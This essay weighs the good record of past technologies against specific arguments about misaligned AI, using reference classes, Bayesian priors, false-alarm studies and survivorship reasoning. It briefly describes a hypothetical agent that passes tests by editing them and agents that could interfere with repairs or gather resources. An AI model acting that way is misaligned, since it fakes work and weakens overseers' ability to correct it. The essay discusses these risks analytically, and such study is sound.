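# How much the good record of past technologies should count against specific arguments about misaligned AI

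## The question and the terms it uses

Two kinds of evidence about how artificial intelligence (AI) will turn out point in different directions. The first is the record of past technologies. People have invented a great many things, some of them frightening at first, and humanity has survived and is for the most part richer and healthier. The second is a body of argument specific to AI, chiefly that AI systems able to plan and act on their own could come to pursue goals their developers never intended. How much the good record should count against that argument is a question about probability as much as about AI, and much of the vocabulary used to discuss it comes from the psychology of forecasting.

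A person who reasons from the record might say that people tend to predict disaster when a new technology arrives, and that the disasters mostly don't happen or can be repaired. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* argues similarly that people have developed many technologies, that none has caused a catastrophe as the essay defines one, and that the mere presence of technology therefore cannot push the estimated risk far above its historical rate. On this view, anyone who claims AI is an exception has to show what is new about it, and should remember that earlier alarms also had persuasive arguments behind them.

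A person who reasons from the likely behaviour of AI agents answers that the long record of past technologies is mostly about tools, not agents. A steam engine can explode, but it does not pursue a goal. Developers train an AI system instead of writing out its behaviour line by line. Training rewards what the system does, which leaves open what it will aim at in situations the training never covered. A capable system with the wrong aim could interfere with the kind of repairs that made earlier technologies safe.

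### Misaligned agents

An agent here is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal and adjusts them based on the results. An example is a program that receives a bug report, reads the code, writes a fix, runs the tests and tries again if they fail. A misaligned agent plans and acts towards goals its developers did not intend.

Suppose the developers reward the bug-fixing agent whenever the tests pass. What they want is working code. But two quite different dispositions would earn full marks: repairing the code, and getting the tests to pass by any available means, which includes editing the tests. As long as repairing the code is the easiest way to pass, the agent's behaviour gives no clue which of the two the training has produced. ("Goal" here describes what the system's behaviour reliably steers towards. It carries no claim that the system has feelings or wishes.)

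A misaligned agent is different from a broken one, because the worry is about systems that do the wrong thing very well. It is also different from an obedient system used by a criminal. That is misuse, and history is a more obvious guide to misuse because people have always misused inventions.

### The inside view and the outside view

The contrast that both sides now use comes from *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the business-strategy scholar Dan Lovallo. The paper argued that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect past statistics when they judge a current plan. They base their forecasts on the plan itself and on scenarios for carrying it out, which makes the forecasts too optimistic. Kahneman and Lovallo's remedy is to set aside most of the details and look at how a class of similar projects fared.

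In *Beware the 'inside view'*, Kahneman illustrates this with an embarrassing experience of his own. In the 1970s he assembled a team to design a school curriculum on judgement and decision making for the Israeli Ministry of Education, and to write the textbook. After about a year the team had a detailed outline and a couple of chapters, and Kahneman asked everyone to write down privately how long it would take to submit a finished draft. The answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how other teams had fared from the same stage. Fox said that about 40% had never finished and that the rest, as far as he could recall, had taken seven to ten years. He also rated Kahneman's team slightly below average. The team carried on and finished the book eight years later, but it was never used.

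The two-year estimate is an inside view, which is a forecast made from a model of how the particular case works. Here the model was based on the number of chapters and the pace so far. Fox's figures give an outside view, which is a forecast made from the frequency of outcomes in a reference class. A reference class is a set of past cases similar enough to the new one for their frequencies to guide a forecast. Fox already knew those figures when, moments earlier, he gave an estimate as hopeful as everyone else's.

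Kahneman argues that the statistics did better than the plan because the plan left out the divorces, the illnesses and the crises of coordination with the bureaucracy. Each was too improbable to foresee, but it was likely that some such event would happen. The histories of the earlier teams already included such events, so nobody had to name them in advance. Kahneman calls the accuracy of Fox's forecast a fluke, and claims only that the outside view, with a properly chosen reference class, indicates roughly where the answer lies.

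Much depends on what counts as "properly chosen". In McKinsey's interview *How to take the ‘outside view’*, Lovallo advises teams to agree on the reference cases before anyone sees the answer, because otherwise people can adjust the cases until they like the result. He also recommends using many cases. In a study that forecast films' box-office takings, he used a reference class of 40 other films, whereas a studio head told him that the studio sometimes used one comparison and never more than two. One or two cases are too few to give a meaningful frequency. People also disagree about which cases belong in a reference class for AI.

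The textbook story also differs from the AI dispute in that Fox's record was grim and the team's plan was optimistic, while with AI the record is reassuring and the detailed model is alarming. The same reasoning can still apply, since unforeseen events can prevent a catastrophe as well as disrupt a textbook project. But the classic examples are of people who were too optimistic about their own projects, and they transfer less directly to people who may be too fearful about someone else's. If anything, they apply better to a developer who expects to make its own system safe on schedule.

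### Priors, odds and likelihood ratios

Fox's 40% is an example of what Kahneman calls a baseline prediction, the forecast to make about a case when only its category is known. It is an anchor to be adjusted as details come in. It serves as a prior, the probability given to a claim before considering the evidence or argument at hand. Priors can come from a reference class or from other sources, such as a theory or a hunch. The technology prior is the expectation, based on the record of earlier technologies, that a new technology will go well.

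How far to adjust is a matter of arithmetic, as one of Kahneman's examples shows. If all you know about a woman is that she lives in New York City, your best guess of her height is the average for women there. If you then learn that her son is the starting centre of his high school basketball team, your best guess is higher.

To put numbers on this (the numbers are invented), take the claim that she is over 175 cm tall, and say that one woman in 20 is. The prior is 5%. Odds express the same thing as a ratio of the chance that the claim is true to the chance that it is false, so here they are 1 to 19. Now suppose that 8 in every 1,000 tall women have a son who is a starting centre, against 1 in every 1,000 of the rest. The evidence is then eight times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. That figure is the likelihood ratio, and it multiplies the prior odds:

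odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The new odds are 8 to 19. The probability is the first number divided by the sum of both, which is 8/27, or about 30%. The news about the son has raised the probability that she is taller than 175 cm sixfold, but she is still more likely than not to be 175 cm or under.

Having such a son is rare among tall and short women alike, but this doesn't matter because only the ratio of the two figures enters the calculation. The prior does matter a great deal. A likelihood ratio of 8 raises a prior of 50% to about 89%, but raises a prior of 0.1% to only about 0.8%. Two people can therefore agree exactly on how strong a piece of evidence is and still reach very different conclusions, which is one way to read the disagreement about AI.

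Evidence can also count against a hypothesis, in which case the likelihood ratio is below 1 and the odds fall. A ratio of exactly 1 leaves the odds unchanged, however vivid the evidence is.

The economist Zach Freitas-Groff recommends treating arguments the same way. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), he collects reference classes for the danger from superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people in every area. He suggests using them as a starting point, then updating by asking what odds ratio each intuitive argument implies. The multiplication is the same as for a fact about a basketball team, though the ratio is much harder to estimate for an argument.

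### What people now call the outside view

Lovallo says in the McKinsey interview that he and Kahneman "really screwed up" in choosing the label "outside view", because people take it to mean an outside party's opinion, when the two of them meant statistical data. *Inside vs. outside view*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, notes that some writers use the two terms to contrast reasoning alone with taking other people's conclusions into account, while others use them to contrast first-person and third-person perspectives.

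The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thinks the drift in the meaning of "outside view" has done real damage. *Taboo “Outside View”* (Kokotajlo 2021) lists what he had heard people call by that name. The list includes forecasting from a reference class, but also extrapolating a trend, averaging several methods by feel, correcting for a suspected bias, deferring to experts or markets, distrusting claims that sound weird, and stating a "prior" that is only intuition. After a correction from the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, he added analogy, which resembles a reference class but has fewer cases and looser similarities. His list for "inside view" is just as mixed, and one well-known model of when advanced AI will arrive is on both lists.

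The classification of trend extrapolation as an inside or outside method has even changed. Hanson (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, quotes a 2002 summary by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers that lists it as a way to make an inside forecast.

The cost is easy to see if one takes the sentence "on the outside view, AI will be fine" and asks what the speaker has actually done:

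- counted the inventions that once looked threatening and found how many led to catastrophe (a reference class);
- noticed that AI resembles electricity in some respects (an analogy);
- observed that most economists seem unworried (deference);
- felt that the whole subject sounds like science fiction (distrust of strange claims);
- found the idea implausible, and left it there (intuition).

Kokotajlo says every tool on his lists is appropriate in some situations. His objection is that the research supporting the outside view was about reference classes, and other methods get credit for it because they share the name. Bias correction is his clearest example. The original lesson was that a reference class can correct a bias. Someone who suspects a bias and adjusts an estimate by whatever amount feels right is not using a reference class, and has probably not looked for biases in the other direction.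 The objection also applies to forecasters who are worried about AI, because the "inside view" list includes deferring to a few trusted people, which can be mistaken for having a model.

He wants people to drop both terms and name the method they are using. It remains uncertain how common the abuse is, because his guess that only about 20% of uses involve a reference class is based on memories of conversations, as are the lists.

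Some readers thought Kokotajlo's proposal went too far. One reviewer commented on his post that people also misuse "truth" and "entropy", and that the sensible course is to ask speakers what they mean. Kokotajlo called this milder proposal very sensible but stood by his own. Another reader saw a real division between the two untidy lists of methods. In this reader's view, the "outside" methods look for patterns and treat them as evidence, while the "inside" methods look for mechanisms and reason about causes. The terms would then indicate what kind of argument is coming, without implying that either kind is better.

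That reply seems right but incomplete. The record of technology is a pattern and the case for misaligned agents describes a mechanism, and it is useful to have words for the difference. But only a reference class comes with a frequency, so only the narrow sense of "outside view" can supply a prior for the arithmetic above without someone having to judge what number fits an impression.

The distinction also helps in judging when a pattern should be set aside. *The Outside View isn’t magic* (2017) treats the outside view as ordinary induction, whose main use is to reveal that a model is incomplete or that the person using it is biased. The post argues that the outside view adds nothing once a model explains the data well. For AI, the weight of the technology record would then depend on how good the models of agent behaviour are, which people also disagree about.

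### Three things "goes well" can mean

A prior is a probability assigned to a specific claim, but "technology goes well" could mean at least three different claims, and the record supports some of them much more strongly than others.

The weakest standard for a good record is that the technology does not cause human extinction. Every past technology has met this standard, but if one had not, nobody would be alive to examine the record.

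A more demanding claim is that the technology does no lasting harm on a large scale, and here the record is less clear. The review *Extinction of the human species* lists climate change, environmental degradation and nuclear weapons among the threats that human activity has created, alongside newer ones from AI and engineered biology. Whether fossil fuels or nuclear weapons fail this standard depends on how much harm counts as large-scale and, for nuclear weapons, also on future events.

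The remaining claim is that the benefits outweigh the harms. Most people who praise the record probably mean this. The claim allows for a good deal of damage, since one can believe that fossil fuels have done lasting, large-scale harm and also that industrial society was worth having. Estimating how often it holds requires weighing different kinds of benefit and harm against each other, which is unnecessary when the question is whether a technology caused extinction.

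Each claim therefore yields a different prior, and the prior for one cannot be used for another. No past technology has caused human extinction, but it does not follow that lasting harm is equally rare. Even if a high share of inventions have done more good than harm, that does not settle how likely the worst outcomes are. The term "existential catastrophe" covers both human extinction and a collapse from which humanity never recovers, so it includes the failure of the first claim and the most extreme failures of the second.

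Freitas-Groff's estimates show how much the choice of outcome can matter. His reference classes include earlier inventions, the effect of humans on other species, the power of governments and corporations, and the defect rates of consumer products. For human extinction caused by AGI by 2070, they give priors between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, with averages from about 0.03% to 4% depending on the method. For the share of humanity's present resources that AGI would come to control, the range is 5% to 60%, with averages of about 16% to 26%. He describes the exercise as rough and full of judgement calls, and AGI control of resources is not the same as harm (he notes that it could in theory increase human potential). Still, the wide gap between the two sets of estimates matters because much of the worry about misaligned agents is that people could survive and yet permanently lose control of their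 future, which a low probability of extinction does not rule out.

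## How a prior is calculated from past technologies

The reference class closest to what people mean by "the record of technology" is a list of past inventions. Freitas-Groff made one by going through a timeline of historic inventions and picking those for which he could construct a story ending in something like human extinction. None has ended that way, so the frequency of extinction on his list is zero. That doesn't show that the chance for the next invention is zero, just as five years without a crash don't show that a driver cannot crash. Estimating that chance from the record also requires a starting belief about how high the rate might be.

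### From a clean record to a probability

The calculation treats each invention as a trial with the same unknown chance, p, of causing extinction. Before looking at the record, the forecaster spreads belief over all possible values of p, from 0 to 1. The beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), is a convenient way to describe this spread. Its average is a/(a + b), and it works as if the forecaster had already seen a cases that ended in extinction and b cases that did not.

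Freitas-Groff starts from the Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), which favours rates near 0% or 100% over rates in the middle. The obvious alternative is the uniform distribution, Beta(1, 1), in which every rate is equally likely. Both have an average of 50%.

If the rate is p, the chance that n inventions in a row turn out harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ. Multiplying the height of the starting curve by this number, at every value of p, cuts down the high rates far more than the low ones. The result (after rescaling) is another beta distribution. More generally, if k of the n inventions caused extinction and the rest did not, the new curve is Beta(a + k, b + n − k). Its average is the chance that the next invention causes extinction:

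probability = (a + k) / (a + b + n)

With no failures, k is zero, and the formula gives 0.5/(n + 1) from the Jeffreys start and 1/(n + 2) from the uniform start. From the Jeffreys start, the estimate falls from 50% to 25% after one harmless invention, about 17% after two and 5% after nine.

A longer record of harmless inventions does not show which start was right. The uniform start would still give nearly double the Jeffreys answer, because the top of the fraction stays at a, which somebody chose before looking at any inventions. If 10 out of 81 inventions had caused extinction, the Jeffreys start would give 12.8% and the uniform start 13.3%, so the choice would matter little.

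Few people would initially put the chance of extinction from a new invention at 50%, so we can try a more sceptical prior. Beta(1, 99) and Beta(0.01, 0.99) both have an average of 1%, but 81 harmless inventions lower the first average to 0.55% and the second to 0.012%. The first prior suits someone who is fairly sure the rate is around 1% and needs a lot of evidence to change their mind. The second suits someone who thinks inventions of this kind are almost certainly either all harmless or all deadly, so a few harmless ones nearly settle the question. Two people can thus start with the same probability, look at the same record, and reach estimates that differ by a factor of more than 40.

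### What counts as one invention

Freitas-Groff's estimates of the chance that a threatening invention causes extinction within 50 years range from 0.61% to 6.33%, with a weighted mean of 3.94%. Solving his formula for the number of cases gives the count behind each estimate. The uniform column in the table shows the results of the other formula for the same counts.

| How he counted | Cases | Jeffreys start | Uniform start | Rate that would leave the record clean 1 time in 100 |
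|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each invention singly | about 81 | 0.61% | 1.2% | 5.5% |
| Distinct categories of invention | about 9 | 5.0% | 9.1% | 40% |
| Estimate based on today's emerging technologies | about 7 | 6.3% | 11% | 49% |

Grouping the 81 inventions into nine categories raises the estimate about eightfold, because with no failures the estimate is almost inversely proportional to the number of cases. The inventions are grouped because the formula assumes independent trials. If a list includes a long series of improved explosives, the fact that the tenth did not end the world adds little evidence beyond the first nine.

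Freitas-Groff based the highest estimate, 6.33%, on technologies now emerging, and it does not depend on grouping. He calculated the share of these technologies that plausibly pose an extinction risk, then used that share to estimate that he would have found about seven past technologies threatening at the time.

The 0.61% and 5.0% figures mostly measure different risks. The first is the risk from a single invention, and the second is roughly the risk from a whole line of inventions. The nine categories contain 81 inventions, an average of nine each. Starting from the 81-case estimate, the chance that at least one of the next nine inventions causes extinction is about 5%. AI is a long series of systems from many developers, so the higher figure is more natural to use if one accepts the starting distribution.

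Freitas-Groff thinks these estimates are probably too high and should perhaps serve as an upper bound, since they start from 50/50 and leave out other evidence, such as the hundreds of thousands of years that humans have survived. He also gives this class much less weight than some of his others. A figure of 5% here means that nine clean cases were only enough to lower a starting belief of 50% that far, not that history has shown a 5% risk.

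The last column of the table avoids the problem because it needs no starting distribution. It gives the rate at which a record of that length would stay clean only one time in 100, so it is a fair guide to which rates the record rules out. If the risk were 10% per invention, a record of 81 independent cases would stay clean about once in 5,000 times, so a clean record that long would be strong evidence against a risk that high. If the risk were 10% per category, all nine categories would stay clean 39% of the time, which makes their clean record weak evidence. Anyone who says history rules out a substantial risk from AI is therefore relying on the longer count, and on the claim that the 81 cases were separate tests.

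### Counting harms short of extinction

If failure means lasting harm on a large scale, the count of failures is no longer zero. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, a 2013 volume of case studies, has a chapter on lead in petrol, and its *Introduction* also lists mercury, tobacco smoke and the insecticide DDT. According to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*, a news report on an earlier volume, asbestos has caused hundreds of thousands of deaths from mesothelioma, a cancer caused by inhaling its fibres. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerant and spray-can gases that thinned the ozone layer, also belong on the list.

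If a list of 81 inventions contained three failures (leaded petrol, asbestos and CFCs), the Jeffreys start would give a prior of 3.5/82, or about 4.3%, and the uniform start would give 4/83, or about 4.8%. Three failures among nine categories would give 35% and 36%. Whether we count inventions or categories, the prior is about seven times as high as the one for extinction, and the choice of start makes little difference.

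The choice of list matters even more here, though. The example includes these three inventions because they went wrong, and the figure of 81 comes from a list that Freitas-Groff drew up for a different purpose. These three failures would be a smaller share of a list of a thousand inventions, but that list would also include other failures, such as mercury and DDT. Someone making a fair count would follow Lovallo's advice and fix the list before looking up how each case turned out.

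Nuclear weapons are hard to score because they came close to causing a disaster that did not happen. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported American missiles that did not exist, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. A compromise between scoring the technology as a success and scoring it as a failure is to count a near miss as a fraction of a failure, equal to the chance that it would have ended badly. Adding 0.2 to a count of three failures changes the estimate very little. In the extinction count, where the numerator is only 0.5, a near miss for extinction worth 0.2 would raise the estimate by 40%.

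If the test is whether benefits outweighed harms, some of these cases may no longer count as failures. One could defend CFCs on balance because they kept food and medicine cold for decades. Leaded petrol is harder to defend because engines could run without lead. With two failures in 81 cases instead of three, the Jeffreys estimate is about 3%.

### How often warnings prove false

Many people who appeal to history are counting past warnings instead of past technologies. The economist Robin Hanson has argued this way for years. In Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), he writes that fears about AI expand to fill the gaps in people's knowledge of future AIs, and that many of these fears are unfounded or overblown. He attributes some of the fear to prejudice against metal minds and some to fear of change. In an earlier passage, which the forum post *Robin Hanson asks why not wait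 on AI risk* quotes, he compares worries about AI to old worries about letting in too many foreigners or letting the young question tradition too freely. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, he warns that a world that votes to stop this change may vote to stop the next one too, until progress ends.

Hanson assumes by default that the future will resemble the past unless someone makes the case for an exception. In a 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he says that most problems are better left until they appear in a substantial form. He asks the interviewers to imagine giving people in the year 1000 the task of handling nuclear war or social media addiction. The example supports waiting better than it supports disbelief, since both problems turned out to be real. He also worries that if people warn too early, the public will have learned to dismiss the warnings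 by the time they matter.

In the same interview he applies the method to timing. He recalls earlier AI booms in the 1930s, the 1960s and 70s, and the 1990s, each based on impressive demonstrations. The boom of 2019 looked to him much like the others, and he thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away. Progress since then has made that timescale look much too long. His mistake shows how a run of similar-looking episodes can mislead people about the next one, though it does not refute his view of the danger.

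Part of his case rests on narrower base rates. In a passage that a reader picked out in the EA Forum discussion *What are reasonable AI fears*, he says that three things are each quite rare: technical advances that come in very large jumps, technologies that improve abilities across the board, and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for long. A scenario that needs all three would then be very rare. The reader replied that the first two look correlated, because a system able to improve itself would probably advance in jumps. Such a correlation would make the scenario less rare. If each feature occurs in one case in ten and they are independent, all three occur together in one case in 1,000. If the first two always occur together, the figure is one in 100.

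In *Will AI Destroy the World?*, Miron makes a simpler version of the argument from past alarms. He recalls that people in the 1960s panicked that automation would cause mass unemployment, but new industries and higher living standards followed. He accepts that this time could be different but thinks that is unlikely.

The share of technologies that turn out well and the share of warnings that turn out false are separate quantities, and one can be high when the other is low. If 50 of 1,000 technologies do serious harm, and people warn about 100 of the 1,000, including 40 of the harmful ones, then 95% of technologies are fine and 60% of warnings are false. A warning still raises the chance that a technology is harmful from 5% to 40%, even though a sceptic can truthfully say that most warnings are false. In the odds formula, a warning has a likelihood ratio of nearly 13, because people warn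 about 80% of the harmful technologies and only about 6% of the harmless ones.

Now suppose people raise the alarm about all 1,000. Then 95% of warnings are false, the likelihood ratio is 1, and a warning is no evidence of danger. Hanson's argument depends on something close to this second case, in which people fear whatever is new. One reader of *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* objected that many people worried about AI, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, very much welcome new technologies in general. If so, their worry cannot simply be a dislike of novelty.

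To find out which world we are in, we would need a list of past alarms and their outcomes. The forum post *Please someone make a dataset of supposed cases of tech* describes asking several people working on AI safety about a dataset of past predictions of doom from new technology, and not finding one. The post also suggests recording details such as whether several people working on a technology thought it dangerous, because warnings from its builders may deserve more weight than those from its enemies.

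The limited historical evidence does not suggest that every invention prompts predictions of apocalypse. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) dates the first popular prediction of a technological apocalypse to the years just after the First World War, when writers across the West feared that ever more powerful weapons would destroy civilisation. If that date is right, railways and electricity arrived without a popular prediction of this kind. The fear of the 1920s is also hard to classify as right or wrong. Civilisation survived, but the next world war killed tens of millions of people and ended with atomic bombs. In testimony published by openparliament.ca, Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI risk, granted that many past warnings had been wrong but said that some were right, and gave nuclear weapons as his example.

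More ordinary dangers have real counts. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms* describes a book in which Allan Mazur of Syracuse University followed up 31 public controversies over technology from 1948 to 1971. An earlier researcher, Edward Lawless, had chosen the cases in the 1970s, when the outcomes of many were still unknown. Mazur judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 mistaken. With this many cases the starting distribution hardly matters, and the formula gives a 58% chance that the next such warning is valid whichever one is used. Warnings that came from normal research at a recognised scientific institution were right more often than those from government agents or citizen groups. Heavy promotion in the press made no difference to how often warnings were right, so hype is no reason to think a danger false.

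Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the European Environment Agency's 2013 volume, went looking for false alarms in particular. They searched the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", interviewed experts in universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks, and collected 88 cases that somebody had called a needless regulatory response. They then checked each case against scientific reviews, preferring those of international bodies such as the World Health Organization. Their verdicts were:

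- 28 real risks, including ozone loss and asbestos in schools;
- 32 cases still undecided;
- 11 alarms on which no regulator acted;
- 7 cases in which critics had looked at only part of the risk;
- 6 trade-offs, in which reducing one risk could increase another;
- 4 genuine false positives.

The four are the American warning label on saccharin, the 1976 mass vaccination against swine flu, the reluctance to approve food irradiation, and the planting of extra maize in 1971 against a blight that did much less damage than expected.

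Four out of 88 understates how often warnings prove false, because a case counted as a false positive only if regulators took action and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the suspected risk was absent. The claim that the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine causes autism was a false alarm, but it is not among the four because no regulator restricted the vaccine. Among just the real risks and the four false positives, 88% of the warnings were true. Counting the 11 unregulated alarms as false too lowers this to 65%, and counting all the undecided cases as false lowers it to 37%.

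The sample is biased in both directions. Critics had already picked out these warnings as mistaken, so a fair sample of warnings would probably contain more true ones. But Hansen and Tickner readily classify warnings as real risks. Their real risks include monosodium glutamate, a flavouring that the US Food and Drug Administration regards as generally safe. They credit seven cases to Mazur's book and accept none of them as a false positive. They acknowledge that other researchers might sort the cases differently.

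A warning that people act on can also look false afterwards. Ozone loss is on the list of 88 because a critic had dismissed it as a scare. According to CHE (2013), a network concerned with health and the environment, action on CFCs from 1987 prevented about 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts. Someone who remembers the alarm and sees no epidemic of skin cancer could easily conclude that the alarm was false.

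Both reviews make it hard to argue that warnings about technology are nearly always wrong. But they cover health and environmental dangers, many of which scientists could measure in animals or patients. No similar count exists for warnings of human extinction, and even a complete record would contain none that had come true, because no one would have survived to keep it.

### What survivors can observe

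Extinction would leave nobody to examine the record, so anyone who lists past technologies will find that none caused extinction, whether the true rate per invention is tiny or large. This is a problem for the beta calculation, which treats each harmless invention as a test in which someone could have observed an extinction.

Suppose there are 1,000 civilisations whose inventions each carry a 0.1% risk of extinction, and 1,000 whose inventions each carry a 5% risk. After 81 inventions, about 922 of the safer civilisations survive and about 16 of the more dangerous ones. All the survivors see the same clean record. If both groups exist, and all you know is that you live in one of the surviving civilisations, the odds are 922 to 16 that it is one of the safer ones. The clean record then counts fully as evidence of low risk, even though no survivor could have seen any other record.

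Philosophers have not settled how to treat the record when only one group exists and you don't know which, because some survivors would see a clean record in either case. On one view, you should take your own existence as given, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the record is no evidence about the extinction rate. On another, your existence is itself evidence, because you were more likely to be here if the risk was low, so the ordinary calculation applies. The second view is supported by the common intuition that someone who has survived 81 rounds of Russian roulette with an unfamiliar gun has good reason to suspect it was never loaded, even though they could not have lived to notice that it was.

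Even on the first view, survivorship can only remove evidence of safety, not make a clean record evidence of danger. Anyone who discards the extinction count returns to the probability they held before considering it, which for most people was not 50%.

Looking at disasters that stop short of extinction avoids much of the problem. If inventions often came close to killing everyone, some of them should have killed a billion people. None has, and this is informative because most people would have survived to record such a disaster. The inference is weaker for a danger that would either do little harm or kill everyone, and Freitas-Groff thinks goal-seeking behaviour makes complete extinction more likely than an accident would.

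Survivorship bias has almost no effect on the count of lesser harms, such as lead poisoning, mesothelioma and damage to the ozone layer, because they leave plenty of people alive to observe them. A decade without a new harm like those from asbestos is therefore ordinary evidence, and people can use it to lower their estimate of how often such harms occur.

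## Which past cases AI should be compared with

AI can be compared with several sets of past cases, and disasters were far more common in some sets than in others. The calculation from past inventions treats AI as one more invention. AI is also a commercial product and one of the things that people say could wipe out humanity, and it may become a newcomer that is cleverer than the species already here.

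### One event, many classes

Philosophers call this the reference class problem. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek (2007) says it arises when an event can be classified in various ways and its probability changes with the classification. He argues that the problem affects every account of probability that gives real guidance about what to believe, although many philosophers had thought it affected only frequentism, which defines probability as a frequency. Part of his answer is that an event has a probability only given some description of it. This removes the puzzle about what probability is, but he concedes that it leaves open which description to rely on.

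Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, illustrate the difficulty with an old puzzle about a rodeo. A thousand people attended and only ten of them paid. Ten of those attending were Boy Scouts, of whom nine paid, and three were Canadians, of whom two paid. Alfred was there, and he is both a Scout and a Canadian. The chance that he didn't pay is 99% if we go by the whole crowd, 10% if we go by the Scouts and 33% if we go by the Canadians. (As it happens, these numbers give Alfred away. Nine Scouts and two Canadians would make eleven payers, but only ten people paid, so one payer must be both, and nobody but Alfred is. With 12 payers the puzzle returns.)

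There were no other Canadian Scouts to look at, and forecasters have the same problem with any new case. No past case is identical to it, so they have to use past cases that differ from it, and there are many ways to choose them.

Roth and Tolbert argue that the problem shrinks when someone makes many predictions at once. Suppose two statistical models disagree about which of a hospital's patients will soon be readmitted. The hospital can see what happens to the patients they disagree about and use the results to correct at least one model. It cannot do this for a single patient. The same limit applies to the first superhuman AI, which humanity will build only once.

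### The rival classes

Freitas-Groff worked out what several reference classes imply about the chance that superhuman AGI causes human extinction within 50 years. The figures below are his weighted averages.

| Class | Chance of extinction within 50 years | What he counted |
|---|---|---|
| Newly dominant species | 6.69% | Other species lost after a more capable one arrived |
| Past inventions | 3.94% | Threatening inventions, none of which caused extinction |
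| Product defects | 2.29% | Serious faults in cars, drugs and meat |
| Current AI systems | 0.07% | Deaths in reported AI incidents, extrapolated to 8 billion |
| Known extinction threats | 0.005% | Asteroids, exploding stars, nuclear war, bioterrorism and others |

The top figure is more than a thousand times the bottom one, and AI has some claim to belong in every row.

One reason to compare AGI with known extinction threats is that the case for its danger rests mostly on argument, which makes it fairly typical of the things people say could cause extinction. These threats also give a sense of how hard it is to cause extinction, since almost everyone has to die at around the same time. Freitas-Groff expects the resulting figure to be too low for AGI, which, unlike an asteroid, might seek out survivors. But he included only threats that someone had estimated from evidence, and a reader might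 think that a threat with less evidence deserves a lower number.

Data on product defects are plentiful, but the rate of serious defects depends almost entirely on what counts as serious. Manufacturers eventually recall 58.5% of car models for some defect, and about 8% for faults that could kill. Freitas-Groff's best guess is that a given car's owner has about a 1 in 27 million chance of being killed by a faulty part. Recalls also depend on how strict a society is, and he thinks their rise over the decades reflects growing concern for safety. He considers only one other class of past cases less informative.

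Current AI systems resemble future AI more closely than any other class in the table, but in 2023 there was very little data on them. Freitas-Groff found at most a few dozen incidents in which an AI system had killed people, and more plausibly fewer than ten. He fitted several curves to the death tolls and used them to estimate the chance of 8 billion deaths. None of the curves passed a test of fit, and he warns readers to treat the result with great scepticism.

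He also looked at governments and corporations, which combine many minds and are arguably the only superhuman agents so far. He left this class out of the table because he found nothing in it that resembled extinction. He considered counting minority languages, 90% of which may disappear, but decided that this mostly reflected assimilation. The class still suggests how much of the world's resources a superhuman agent might come to control, and his average is 20%. In the United States, government spending is about 44% of GDP. But organisations consist of people, who often hand over their money and labour willingly, so it is hard to separate what an organisation controls from what its members control.

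### The species comparison

People who worry about AI have long compared it to a new species. Freitas-Groff quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's remark that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves. To quantify the comparison, Freitas-Groff treats humanity as a species picked at random from those that have met a more capable newcomer, and asks what share of them died out.

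Humans spread into new lands between about 40,000 and 4,000 years ago. Around half of the species of megafauna (large animals such as mammoths) died out soon afterwards, as did 67% of the genera (groups of closely related species), the highest figure in his estimates for extinction. But humans are the only clever newcomers with such a record. Chimpanzees and orangutans are clever too, and as far as he knows they have driven nothing to extinction. If the relevant class is great apes, of which there are eight species, the 50% falls to an average of 6.25% per species. If it is primates, of which there are about 450, it falls to 0.11%. The extinctions are the same in each case, but the answer varies 450-fold depending on which species humans are grouped with, so the reference class problem arises again within a single class.

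His 6.69% is a weighted average of figures like these, forecasts of mammal extinctions, and data on invasive animals. On islands, each introduced mammal predator raised a bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points, while introduced plant-eaters had no effect. He also had to guess how much an AGI could do in 50 years. Most of these figures would be near zero if it changed the world no faster than a biological species does, so he gives weight both to that assumption and to a much faster one.

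Comparing AI with animal species is worth taking seriously, in part because the main arguments about AI risk concern intelligence in general. According to one well-known argument, an agent with almost any goal will find it useful to survive and gather resources. If that is right, intelligent animals should show the same tendency, so the record of species can be used to test the argument. The results are mixed, since humans fit the prediction and other apes do not. Freitas-Groff cites the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's observation that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice.

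The mechanisms may also differ. Species die out through hunting, disease and loss of habitat, and an AGI might do none of these things. Freitas-Groff answers that in each case a newcomer spreads out and uses what it finds without regard to its neighbours, which an AGI could also do. But the victims differ greatly, because mammoths were few and slow to breed, whereas there are 8 billion people, who can see a threat coming and organise against it. Freitas-Groff has no strong view on whether the species figures are too high or too low for AGI. If anything, he leans towards too low, because he thinks a newcomer's absolute level of intelligence should matter as well as its lead over others, especially if it can improve itself. But he notes that people, unlike mammoths, may get to design the newcomer.

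### Averaging over classes

Someone who can't decide between classes can average them, giving each a weight that reflects how much they trust it. Suppose a sceptic puts 80% of the weight on known extinction threats and only 20% on new species:

0.8 × 0.005% + 0.2 × 6.69% ≈ 1.3%

Known threats have four-fifths of the weight but contribute only 0.004 percentage points, while the species class supplies more than 99% of the total. Cutting the species class's weight to 1% lowers the total to 0.07%, but the class still supplies over 90% of it. The sceptic would have to give the species class a weight below one in a thousand before known threats made up half of the total.

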